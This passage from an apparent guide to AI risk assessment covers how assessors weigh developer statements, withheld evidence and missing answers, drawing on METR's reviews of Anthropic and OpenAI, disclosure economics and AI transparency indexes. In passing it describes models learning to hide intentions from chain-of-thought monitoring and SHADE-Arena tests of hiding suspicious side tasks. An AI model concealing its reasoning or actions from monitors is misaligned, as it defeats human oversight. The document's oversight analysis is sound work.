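The documents included the unredacted risk report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Material like the test data has an advantage over an answer written for the assessor, because the company produced it for another purpose before knowing what the assessor would ask, but the company still chooses which documents to share.

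Written answers can address the exact point an assessor needs, and METR used follow-up questions to test them. Anthropic first stated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that gets lower rewards for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not directly verify another answer, an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into newer models.

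METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that they could not simply repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. This design is good, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, though one interview is a weak check on ten assumptions.

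METR repeated the exercise for a newer model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). It saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Several answers led METR to soften or drop an objection. For example, METR had doubts about how Anthropic checked whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic privately shared more results from its automated scans and disclosed that a scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which people had then looked at. METR reduced the objection from "significant" to "minor".

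The same review shows that a developer's statement can be accurate but incomplete. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees surveyed believed that Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. That figure alone doesn't show that five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. They may have misunderstood the question or felt pressure to change their minds, and METR was very uncertain how much pressure mattered.

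### Marking which findings depend on non-public evidence

METR tries to indicate wherever non-public evidence informed its conclusions. In the October review, it agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4 based on the evidence and reasoning in the report, but extended this agreement to Opus 4.1 based on redacted information. Because METR separates the two, a reader who is wary of Anthropic can accept the conclusion about Opus 4 and suspend judgment on Opus 4.1.

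Marking is just as useful when a developer's statement leads a reviewer to drop a criticism. In the March review, METR used the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence" where it had dropped a criticism because of something Anthropic told it. Without the label, readers might assume that the public evidence was strong enough, when METR had found it insufficient and the answer to its criticism was private.

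Private information can also count against the developer. Anthropic had published results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed during ordinary work. Anthropic privately told METR that its experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions, but slightly more likely to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Because METR identified Anthropic as the source, readers can understand why METR gives the published score less weight.

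The marks are most useful when a statement turns out to be false, because they show which findings the assessor needs to reopen. METR has continued the practice, for instance in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. At the hospital, the assessor should mark her finding on access to records because it rests on the redacted security report.

### Ways to strengthen a developer statement

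A developer can make a false statement without lying. OpenAI built a system to detect whether training had shown a model's chain of thought to the "graders", the AI models whose scores determine the rewards. When OpenAI scanned past training runs, it found that this had happened by accident for some recent models, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The review does not name GPT-5.1-Codex-Max among the affected models, so it gives no reason to think that OpenAI's statement to METR was false. But before the scan, an employee could have sincerely denied that this had happened to the affected models. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for its model Mythos Preview, and it was at least the second such incident there, according to Redwood Research's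 *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

A good safeguard should therefore catch honest mistakes as well as lies. By that measure, the five main ways to strengthen a statement rank as follows, starting with the strongest:

1. Spot checks. The assessor picks part of the evidence and examines it directly. The hospital's assessor could choose 20 entries at random from the vendor's list of software changes and ask to see what each one did. If one change in ten affected bookings, she would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred did, her chance would fall to 18%, so the size of the check belongs in the report.
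2. Supporting records. The vendor hands over the list of changes itself. Staff who have to produce records may discover their own mistake, much as Anthropic did when METR asked for details. This ranks below a spot check because the vendor selects the records and could leave something out.
3. Specific wording. "No code that creates, moves or cancels bookings has changed since version 2.4" can turn out to be plainly false, whereas "no significant changes" hardly can. The wording should also cover the whole assumption. OpenAI's "direct" training pressure, for example, leaves out the effect that Redwood Research calls spillover, in which training on a model's outputs also changes its reasoning.
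4. Penalties for falsehood. The contract could let the hospital cancel and recover its costs if the statement is untrue. This discourages lying and gives the vendor a reason to check before answering, but it works only if somebody eventually discovers the truth. It may also encourage the vendor's lawyers to add "to the best of our knowledge".
5. A named signatory. A signature from the head of engineering shows who is responsible and whom to ask. On its own it does little to expose an error, particularly if the person signing relies on what colleagues have said.

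The ranking compares the measures one at a time, but they work better together. Specific wording is the natural place to start because it takes almost no effort, and without it assessors have no definite claim to check and courts have none to penalise. A signature is also more useful when a false statement carries a penalty.

### Do conditional conclusions only repeat the company's claims?

A sceptic could say that a conditional conclusion only repeats the company's own claims with an "if" attached. If OpenAI supplies the critical assumptions and METR cannot check them, METR may add little except its reputation. Other people also tend to omit the condition when they summarise the result. METR reduced this risk by mentioning OpenAI's assertions in the summary of its report as well as in the table, but a headline writer could still leave them out.

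The strength of the objection depends on how much the reader trusts the company. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading, Redwood Research describes three ways to treat evidence that a developer has not shared: assume the best, ignore any claim that lacks shared evidence, or assume that the developer is reporting selectively to persuade. OpenAI's case that the accident did little harm looked very reasonable under the first approach, somewhat weaker under the second, and not at all convincing under the third.

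METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would probably fare similarly. A reader who ignores all of OpenAI's statements still has METR's own measurements, including ten attempts at two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. All ten failed, as GPT-5's had. METR's measurements are independent evidence of a modest improvement, which a press release would not provide. But the sceptic is right about a reader who suspects that OpenAI hid a powerful tool or trained the model to conceal its reasoning, because that reader has little reason to accept even those results.

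A conclusion that states the assumptions it depends on shows readers what to question. When METR questioned Anthropic about training pressure, Anthropic's answer changed, and so did the risk report. A vague assurance that the model was safe would not have given METR a specific point to question. Readers can also ask how probable each assumption is, instead of having to accept or reject the whole assessment.

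This reply works only if the statement is public and specific, and someone has enough access to check it. Outsiders cannot question OpenAI's information about the 20-hour limit because it is confidential. They can question its statement about tools, but an ordinary reader cannot search OpenAI's offices for an undisclosed tool. A regulator might be able to, or an assessor with better access the following year.

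The hospital has more leverage than most readers because it has not yet paid. Its board could limit the agent to one small clinic until the vendor provides the list of changes and lets the assessor choose which entries to inspect.

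## What silence and evasive documentation say about risk

The hospital's vendor refused to give the assessor its test results on hidden instructions, and it answered her question about incident notices with a phrase that commits it to nothing. She may suspect that the agent failed the tests and that the notices are slow. That suspicion is justified only to the extent that vendors with bad answers keep quiet more often than vendors with good ones. Economists have worked on this problem since 1981, mostly by studying sellers who know more about a product than their buyers do.

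### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or make a vague claim, but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should assume the box is empty if the seller says nothing.

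The same reasoning applies to vendors of scheduling agents. Suppose their agents' scores for resisting hidden instructions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each vendor knows its own agent's score.

1. At first no vendor publishes, and hospitals assume that every agent has the average score of 50.
2. Every vendor above 50 gains by publishing. The silent vendors now lie between 0 and 50, so hospitals lower their estimate for them to 25.
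3. Hospitals now underrate the vendors between 25 and 50, who therefore publish too. The estimate for the rest falls to 12.5.
4. The process continues until only a vendor with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

Economists call this "unravelling", and it does not require competition. Grossman chose to model a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, because such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead. In his model, even this seller does best by disclosing everything.

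*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when information is missing. An assessor cannot be sceptical about a test she has never heard of, so the argument does not help her with questions she did not ask.

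The argument applies to a vague claim only if somebody could prove the claim false. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because it does not specify what "best" means. If the vendor had promised to report incidents "within 72 hours", the assessor could assume that it sometimes takes the full 72. "In line with industry practice" implies no worst case, so she should treat it as no answer.

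### Why vendors with good results may stay silent

Disclosure can cost a company something, for example when competitors learn from it. Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the argument in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the condition for the threshold score T, at which a firm does equally well by publishing or staying silent:

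T − c = the average score of all firms below T

The left side is the score of a vendor at the threshold minus the disclosure cost c. The right side is the score hospitals assume for a silent vendor. If scores range evenly from 0 to 100, the average below T is T/2, so T = 2c. If the disclosure cost is 10 points, vendors below 20 stay silent and hospitals rate them at 10. If it is 20 points, the threshold rises to 40. If it is 50 points or more, no vendor publishes, and hospitals learn nothing from silence. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, points out that someone who sees only the silence cannot tell whether the vendor is withholding bad news or good news.

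There is evidence that firms withhold information for this reason. Smith cites research showing that companies frequently redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Managers also sometimes refuse to give amounts of money, places and times on conference calls with investors, and researchers attribute this to a wish to protect proprietary information. Assessors tend to ask for the same kind of detail.

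A company has more reason to withhold good news when its competitors could benefit from it. News of strong demand for a type of product might attract rivals, while news of a firm's own technical progress might discourage them. For the hospital's vendor, a high score on hidden instructions resembles news of technical progress. But rivals could copy the method behind the score, so trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding the method than the score.

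Some firms also stay silent because they don't know the answer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information that would not affect their firm's future earnings. In his model, as Smith explains it, a proportion p of managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can hide among them. On the scale from 0 to 100, the threshold is the score that equals the average of the whole silent group:

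T = [50p + (1 − p)T²/200] ÷ [p + (1 − p)T/100]

Suppose 20 of every 100 vendors have never tested their agent against hidden instructions. The formula gives a threshold of about 31. The 20 untested agents would score 50 on average. About 25 other vendors know that their agent scores below 31, and those agents average about 15. Together, the agents of these 45 silent vendors average about 31, but nearly half of the vendors don't know their score. If half of all vendors had never run the test, the threshold would rise to about 41.

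In Dye's model the threshold is always below the average score, so a vendor that knows its agent is above average will publish. In Verrecchia's model a vendor with a very good agent may stay silent if the cost of disclosure is high enough. It therefore helps the assessor to find out whether a vendor is silent because it lacks the information or because disclosing it is too costly. This vendor must know how quickly it warned customers about its last incident, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its vague answer. It also apparently has results from testing for hidden instructions, which it refused to share, although many vendors may never have run such tests. For both questions, the cost of disclosure is the better innocent explanation.

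### Readers who do not draw the inference

The unravelling argument also fails if buyers aren't suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, so withholding often worked.

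Film studios provide a test outside the laboratory. They usually show films to critics before release but sometimes withhold one (a "cold opening"). If audiences took this as a sign of a bad film, a cold opening should bring no extra revenue. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% more domestic box office revenue. Fans also tended to be disappointed by these films, which suggests that some had expected better.

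In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) ranked films by their critics' scores, including reviews that appeared after release. Films that studios had withheld ranked about 32 percentile points below the others on average. Studios withheld about 6% of the films analysed from 2000 to 2005 and about 18% from 2006 to 2009. They may have been learning that audiences did not penalise them for it.

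Brown and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people stop reasoning after different numbers of steps. The simplest moviegoer thinks studios withhold films at random, so he expects a withheld film to be average. A studio that anticipates this will withhold every film below the average. A more careful moviegoer expects the studio to do so and lowers his estimate. Full unravelling requires everyone to continue this reasoning, and the box-office data fit the model with limited reasoning better than one with full unravelling.

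The study does not prove that withholding a film from critics caused the additional revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold and may choose those that lose least from having no reviews. The researchers doubt that a critically acclaimed film would earn more if its studio hid it from critics. The result is good evidence that audiences did not punish studios for their silence, but weaker evidence of how much studios gained from it.

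A hospital board has more at stake than someone buying a cinema ticket, and it can ask an expert. But it may buy only one scheduling agent in ten years, so it will not get the repeated feedback that seems to teach people to distrust silence. The summary it reads may also not mention that the vendor refused to answer. The assessor should therefore report the refusal in the summary and explain how much it changes her estimate.

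### How much a silence should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds:

odds of a bad result after the silence = odds before × (share of bad vendors who stay silent ÷ share of good vendors who stay silent)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a vendor's test result is bad, which is odds of 1 to 4. She asks for the result, and the vendor doesn't answer. If 90% of vendors with bad results and 30% of vendors with good results would refuse to answer, the silence triples the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. She can check this with 100 imaginary vendors. Of the 20 with bad results, 18 are silent, and of the 80 with good results, 24 are silent, so 18 of the 42 silent vendors, or 43%, have bad results.

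If 80% of good vendors would also refuse, the silent group contains 18 bad vendors and 64 good ones. The chance of a bad result is then 22%, barely above the 20% she started with. The table keeps that starting chance and the assumption that 90% of bad vendors stay silent, and changes only the share of good vendors who do.

| Good vendors who stay silent | Silence multiplies the odds by | Chance of a bad result |
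|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 22% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

The behaviour of good vendors thus matters a great deal, but assessors seldom have figures for it. The hospital's assessor could ask other vendors the same question. If four out of five shared their results, a refusal would be unusual and the upper rows would be more realistic. If none did, she would learn little from this vendor's refusal. Without that comparison, she could report a range, such as 22% to 43%, and state the assumptions behind it. Even at 43%, the result is more likely to be good than bad, so she would need a reason other than the odds to score the silence as zero.

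She should be careful about counting several silences as separate evidence. Suppose she wants to know whether the vendor is careless about safety in general. If she starts again from 20% and treats each of its two evasions as tripling the odds, she gets odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. But if one cautious lawyer handles all the vendor's correspondence, both evasions may come from the same decision. The second would then add almost nothing to the first, and 43%, the result of tripling the odds only once, would be a better estimate.

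### Companies that can leave an assessment unseen

A similar problem arises when companies can withdraw from an assessment without anyone outside knowing, as METR allowed in its 2026 pilot. Suppose 100 companies join such an assessment and 20 of them have a serious weakness. After seeing the draft findings, 10 of those 20 withdraw, and so do 8 of the other 80. The published report then covers 82 companies, of which 10, or about 12%, have a serious weakness, compared with 20% of those that joined. A reader who assumed the report was representative of the industry would be too optimistic, even if every finding were correct.

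Ten of the 18 companies that left, or 56%, are weak, so a visible departure would be quite strong evidence against a company. But readers cannot distinguish a company that left from one that never joined, so they have no reason to rate it lower for leaving. This removes the pressure that drives unravelling, because Milgrom's sceptical buyer must be able to notice that something is missing.

An assessor can restore some of the pressure on companies by publishing how many started and how many finished, without naming those that left. Readers could then adjust for the missing companies. In a small industry, they might also guess who left, which could deter companies from joining. An assessor who depends on voluntary access may reasonably accept silent exits to have an assessment at all, but should then avoid drawing conclusions about the whole industry from the companies that stayed.

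### Signs of evasive documentation

Most developers publish something, so assessors get vague or partial answers more often than complete silence. Four signs are worth looking for, and each has appeared in a leading developer's documents or statements since 2025.

Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on its models' reasoning was "negligible". A reader cannot check an undefined term like this without knowing how much pressure would count as more than negligible. An assessor should ask for the number behind such a term, or what result would have made the developer choose a different word.

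OpenAI reports outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant", so readers don't know how many findings there were in total. If three are published, it would be reassuring to learn that there were only three, but a total of thirty would raise questions about the other 27. Likewise, if the hospital's vendor says its agent blocked 400 attacks, the assessor needs to know how many attacks there were.

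One of OpenAI's answers to METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on results for an earlier model, GPT-5. Evidence about an older version can be useful if little has changed, but the developer should explain why it still applies. Comparing the version number on each result with the one on the contract takes a few minutes.

Some replies answer a different question from the one asked. METR, for example, was concerned about any incentive to hide information, but OpenAI denied only "direct" training pressure, and training can also create an incentive indirectly. Such a mismatch is hard to notice because the reply sounds like an answer. An assessor can check for it by writing the question above the reply and marking every word in the question that the reply does not address, which here would be "incentive".

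Signs of evasive writing more often justify asking a further question than lowering a rating. Hurried or inexperienced writers produce them without meaning to hide anything. The examples also come from companies that answered questions they could have ignored. A developer that publishes 200 pages gives critics far more sentences to object to than one that publishes five, so an assessor who counted evasive phrases would reward the developer that disclosed least. Assessors should look first for subjects that the documents don't cover at all.

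### DeepSeek V3.2

In December 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The company claimed that it competed with the best US models, though it was slightly behind them. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the system card did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private, and that outsiders could not know.

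DeepSeek's silence about tests for dangerous abilities is fairly good evidence that it did not run any on the model, because a company that had run such tests could at least have named them without revealing anything sensitive. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company that expects its customers not to care about safety tests has little reason to write them up.

The silence is much weaker evidence for the other conclusion, that the model is dangerous. If DeepSeek skipped the tests, it had no results to hide, like Dye's uninformed manager. The more confident a reader is that DeepSeek never tested V3.2, the less they can infer from its silence about what the model can do. Hashim himself thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Even if the silence tripled the odds of danger, a generous assumption, a reader who started at 5% would end up at only 14%.

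Hashim nevertheless argued that skipping the tests would be "extremely irresponsible", and his argument does not depend on V3.2 being dangerous. Users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it after release. He gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate. A developer that releases each new model untested will learn that one is dangerous only after releasing it.

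An assessor could therefore give DeepSeek a poor rating for its testing practice and record the danger of V3.2 as unknown. A single "high risk" label would merge these two judgments and go beyond the evidence. Hashim described the documentation the week V3.2 was released, and developers can publish tests later, so anyone rating the model should look for newer documents first.

### Innocent reasons and the questions that test them

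Vendors usually explain a refusal by citing security, trade secrets or a shortage of staff. Each reason is sometimes true, but a vendor with bad results can give any of them. The assessor can learn more by offering to remove the difficulty and seeing how the vendor responds.

| Reason given | When it is plausible | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The results describe attacks that still work | "May I read the results at your office, without taking a copy?" |
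| Trade secrets | The results would reveal a method that rivals could copy | "Can you leave out the method and tell me how many attacks succeeded, and out of how many?" |
| Small staff | The vendor is slow to answer easy questions too | "Can you send the test log as it is, or give me a date for this one answer?" |
| No result exists | The test is new or expensive | "Have you ever run this test, and if so, when?" |

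The last question separates whether the vendor tested from what it found, so the vendor can answer it without revealing any details of an attack. "We have never run it" is an unwelcome but honest answer, and the hospital then knows it needs to arrange its own test. Security and secrecy are less plausible reasons for refusing even to answer yes or no.

Suppose security concerns are so common that 80% of good vendors refuse at first, which leaves the chance of a bad result at 22%. The assessor then offers to read the results at the vendor's office. If 80% of the bad vendors who refused the first time refuse again, but only 20% of the good ones do, a second refusal multiplies the odds of a bad result by four and raises the chance to 53%. The second refusal is useful evidence, although the first was almost no evidence at all, because the assessor's offer removed the best innocent reason for refusing.

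If a vendor says it is too short-staffed to answer an assessor's questions, the assessor can test this by adding a few that take as much work to answer but whose answers probably flatter the vendor. A short-staffed vendor should be slow to answer all of them. A staff shortage is a poor explanation if the vendor answers the flattering questions the same afternoon but never answers the awkward ones.

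A long-standing policy against disclosure can also be innocent. In Smith's account of costly disclosure, a firm would prefer to commit itself never to disclose, because investors would then, on average, value it at its expected worth and it would save the cost of disclosure. A vendor that has refused every customer since before it ran the test is not reacting to the result. The assessor can ask when the vendor adopted the policy and whether it has ever made an exception. If the vendor shared good results last year but cites a policy against sharing this year, she has reason to worry.

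When the vendor really cannot show its results, the hospital can ask for a guarantee instead. Grossman gives the example of a car whose build quality is hard to verify but whose breakdowns are easy to see. The seller can guarantee the buyer against breakdowns, and in his model a buyer should be suspicious of anything less than a full guarantee. The hospital could likewise ask the vendor to cover its losses if a hidden instruction ever makes the agent change a booking, and the vendor would not have to reveal anything about its defences. A refusal would count against the vendor, but less so if it is small, because one large claim could bankrupt a small company even if its agent is good.

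## Scoring a system when some answers are missing

Follow-up questions and guarantees may not fill every gap, but the hospital's board wants a result it can compare with its 70% pass mark. The agent meets five requirements and fails one, and the other four are unanswered, so it passes only if it meets at least two of those four. The assessor needs a rule for counting the unanswered requirements before she can report a percentage.

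| Rule | Calculation | Result | Does the agent reach 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count missing answers as failures | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% | No |
| Leave missing answers out | 5 ÷ 6 | 83% | Yes |
| Fill them in from similar vendors | (5 + the number that similar vendors would meet) ÷ 10 | 64% or 80% in the example below | Depends on who counts as similar |
| Report bounds | 5 ÷ 10 to 9 ÷ 10 | 50% to 90% | Not settled |
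| Report the score beside the share examined | 5 ÷ 6, and 6 ÷ 10 | 83%, with 60% examined | Depends on how much the hospital wants examined |

The evidence is the same in every row. An assessor who chose the rule after seeing the answers could pass or fail the agent as she liked, so the hospital should choose the rule before she starts.

### Missing at random and not at random

Any rule that gives a single score to a system with missing answers involves a guess about why they are missing. Under a distinction Donald Rubin introduced in 1976, statisticians call answers "missing at random" if, among vendors that look alike to the assessor, those with bad answers are no more likely to skip a question than those with good ones. Despite the name, the gaps can still follow a pattern. For example, small vendors might answer fewer questions because they have fewer staff, and the assessor can correct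 for that by comparing them only with each other.

An answer is "missing not at random" if the answer itself affects whether the assessor receives it, even among vendors that look alike. For example, a vendor may withhold a test result because it is bad.

The hospital probably has both kinds of gap. Its trial of twenty bookings would have been too small whatever the waiting times were, so that gap is unrelated to the answer. The refused test results may be missing because of what they show. The assessor can't tell from her own records whether they are, because the answers she would need to compare are missing.

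A wrong guess about missing answers can cause a large error. In the earlier example, 42 of 100 vendors stayed silent, and 57% of them had good results, compared with 56 of the 58 (97%) that answered. An assessor who assumed that silent vendors resembled the others would overestimate the silent vendors' rate of good results by about 40 percentage points.

### Counting missing answers as failures

An assessor who scores every missing answer as zero treats the vendor as if it withholds answers only when it has failed. This gives a score of 50%, the lowest consistent with the evidence, and the vendor cannot raise it by withholding answers.

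But the hospital ran the trial that was too small, so it seems unfair to mark the vendor down for that gap. If the assessor leaves out the trial and counts the other three gaps as failures, the score is five out of nine, or 56%. The agent still fails, but for reasons the vendor could have addressed.

A vendor can exploit this rule by hiding its failures, since a failure and a missing answer both score zero. The hospital's vendor admitted that staff cannot restore the previous day's schedule. It would have scored the same if it had kept quiet, but the hospital would not have known to keep its own backup. A vendor may also send a vague policy document in the hope that the assessor will count any reply as a pass.

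### Leaving missing answers out

Dividing the five passes by the six answered requirements gives the same score as assuming that the agent meets the four missing ones at the same rate. Five-sixths of four is about 3.3, and adding this to the five known passes gives 8.3 out of ten, or 83%. The assessor has little reason to assume that the rates are the same, because an agent that logs every change may still obey an instruction hidden in a patient's message.

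The rule is right for requirements that don't apply. If patients could book only through a form with fixed choices, the hospital could reasonably drop the requirement about hidden instructions in messages and score the agent out of nine.

This is the easiest of the five rules to exploit when the questions do apply. If the vendor had also refused to explain how staff restore a schedule, its score would have risen from 83% to 100%. A vendor that answered one easy question and refused the other nine would also score 100%.

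### Filling in answers from similar vendors

Imputation means filling in missing values from other data. Suppose the assessor has figures showing what share of vendors in each of two groups meets the four open requirements.

| Requirement | Large suppliers of hospital software | Small makers of scheduling agents |
|---|---|---|
| Resists hidden instructions | 60% | 20% |
| Tells customers quickly about incidents | 90% | 40% |
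| Does not make patients who write poor English wait longer | 70% | 30% |
| Keeps bookings correct when the system is busy | 80% | 50% |
| Expected number met | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| The agent's score | 80% | 64% |

The agent passes if the assessor compares its maker with the large suppliers and fails if she compares it with the small ones. A medium-sized company that sells several products to hospitals could belong in either group. The method also works only if answers are missing at random within the chosen group. If the assessor's figures come from vendors that chose to publish, they will probably be too high for a vendor that refused.

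Imputation is more useful for estimating an average over hundreds of vendors, where errors in both directions can partly cancel, than for deciding whether to buy one agent. A score of 80% would count three requirements that nobody had confirmed this agent met.

A vendor whose results are below its group's average gains by withholding them, because the assessor replaces them with that average. The vendor can also argue that it belongs in a higher-scoring group. Its score then rises whenever other vendors in the group publish good results, because those results raise the average.

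### Reporting bounds

Bounds are the lowest and highest scores the agent could have, depending on the missing answers. The agent scores 50% if it fails all four open requirements and 90% if it meets them all. The assessor can calculate these bounds without knowing why the answers are missing.

The economist Charles Manski has argued since the late 1980s that researchers should begin with what the data show without such assumptions, and then add assumptions openly. His "law of decreasing credibility" is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger. Critics find bounds too wide to be useful. Manski's answer is that a wide range reflects how little the data establish, and that a precise figure only hides this. Readers can also see what each further assumption would add. At the hospital, the bounds narrow as follows:

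| Assumption added to those above it | Bounds |
|---|---|
| None | 50% to 90% |
| The agent failed the refused tests on hidden instructions | 50% to 80% |
| The vendor is too slow to report incidents | 50% to 70% |
| Last year's load test still applies to the current version | 60% to 70% |

Under all three assumptions, the verdict depends only on waiting times, which the hospital can measure in a larger trial without the vendor's permission. Readers who reject the assumption about incident notices can use an upper bound of 80% instead.

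The board can still reach a verdict when the bounds are wide. An agent that met seven of ten requirements, with no answers for the other three, would score between 70% and 100%, so it would pass whatever the missing answers were. An agent that failed four could not score above 60%. The board could pass an agent whose lower bound is at least 70%, fail one whose upper bound is below 70%, and ask for more evidence about the rest.

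A vendor cannot raise the lower bound by withholding evidence, but it can keep the upper bound from falling. If this vendor had hidden its problem with restoring schedules, the bounds would have been 50% to 100% instead of 50% to 90%. The higher upper bound helps the vendor if the board looks only at that bound or takes the midpoint. Even the midpoint of 50% and 90% is exactly 70%, so a board that used it would pass the agent by assuming, without evidence, that the agent meets two of the four open requirements.

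The range also covers only the missing answers. The assessor could still be wrong about one of the five requirements she marked as met.

### Reporting a score beside the share examined

The assessor could instead report that the agent met 83% of the requirements she could settle, and that she could settle 60% of them. The two figures contain the same information as the bounds:

lower bound = score × share examined = 83% × 60% = 50%

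upper bound = lower bound + share not examined = 50% + 40% = 90%

This result, too, requires no assumption about why answers are missing. But the board must decide how much the assessor has to examine before it will accept the score. If the board requires 50%, the agent passes with a score of 83%, but if it requires 80%, the assessor cannot give a verdict yet.

A vendor can answer the easiest questions until it reaches the minimum and then stop. The hospital can prevent this by naming requirements that the assessor must always examine, such as resistance to hidden instructions. The vendor's sales staff can also quote the 83% and omit the 60%. Bounds are safer here, because a board that sees "50% to 90%" beside a pass mark of 70% will notice that the system could either pass or fail.

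### Disagreement among sustainability raters

Investors already use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from agencies that fill gaps in company data in different ways. These agencies often disagree about the same company. In one comparison of six agencies, the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Caprioli, Foschi and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising ESG*, attribute part of the inconsistency to missing data, because ESG data often have large gaps and raters fill them in different ways. They compared several methods for filling these gaps. One, k-nearest neighbours, estimates a company's missing figure from those of the most similar companies, much as the hospital's assessor might use similar vendors. Another, gradient boosting, combines many simple prediction rules. The researchers also used prediction intervals, which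 show how uncertain each estimate is by giving a likely range for the missing figure.

In the hospital example, the choice of method alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival vendor answers all ten questions and meets seven requirements, so it scores 70% under every rule. Two raters who agree about every fact would then recommend different products. One counts missing answers as failures, which puts the rival 20 points ahead of the first vendor. The other leaves them out, which puts the rival 13 points behind.

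Missing answers are only one reason raters disagree. Pena (2026) cites research that divides disagreement into scope (which topics raters cover), measurement (how they measure each topic) and weight (how much each topic counts towards the total). Spira (2024) also lists raters filling gaps and companies disclosing more as causes. More disclosure would therefore reduce guesswork, but it might not make raters agree.

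### Three indexes of AI companies and products

Three recent AI indexes each treat undisclosed items differently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their main models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 AI agents, products that can carry out tasks with limited human involvement.

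| Index by | An undisclosed item | Response from companies | Headline result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Scores zero | 7 of the 23 contacted submitted reports | Average of 41 out of 100 | Disclosure |
| Future of Life Institute | Each expert decides | 5 of 9 answered a survey | Highest grade C+, three companies failed | A mixture of safety and disclosure |
| Staufer and colleagues | "None found" | 23% replied, and only 4 of 30 commented in substance | No public information in 135 of 240 safety fields | Disclosure |

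#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company discloses enough information. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company gets the same point whether the risk test results it publishes are alarming or reassuring, so IBM's score shows that it is open about its model but doesn't show that the model is safe.

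Undisclosed items don't always score zero. A company receives the point if it explains that it lacks the information and names whoever has it, such as the cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used. It generally also receives the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it is clear about the contract. It makes sense not to penalise companies for information they don't hold. But a company negotiates its own contracts, so it could agree to secrecy and then receive a point for disclosing the agreement.

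A zero can also mean that the searchers missed something. For six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched public sources themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on eight. The researchers combined the two searches and sent all 13 companies their provisional scores. After the companies replied, scores rose by almost ten points on average. Some provisional zeros were evidently due to incomplete evidence or to disclosures the companies had not yet made.

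The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the fall is poor evidence of how much company behaviour changed, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several stricter. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

#### The AI Safety Index

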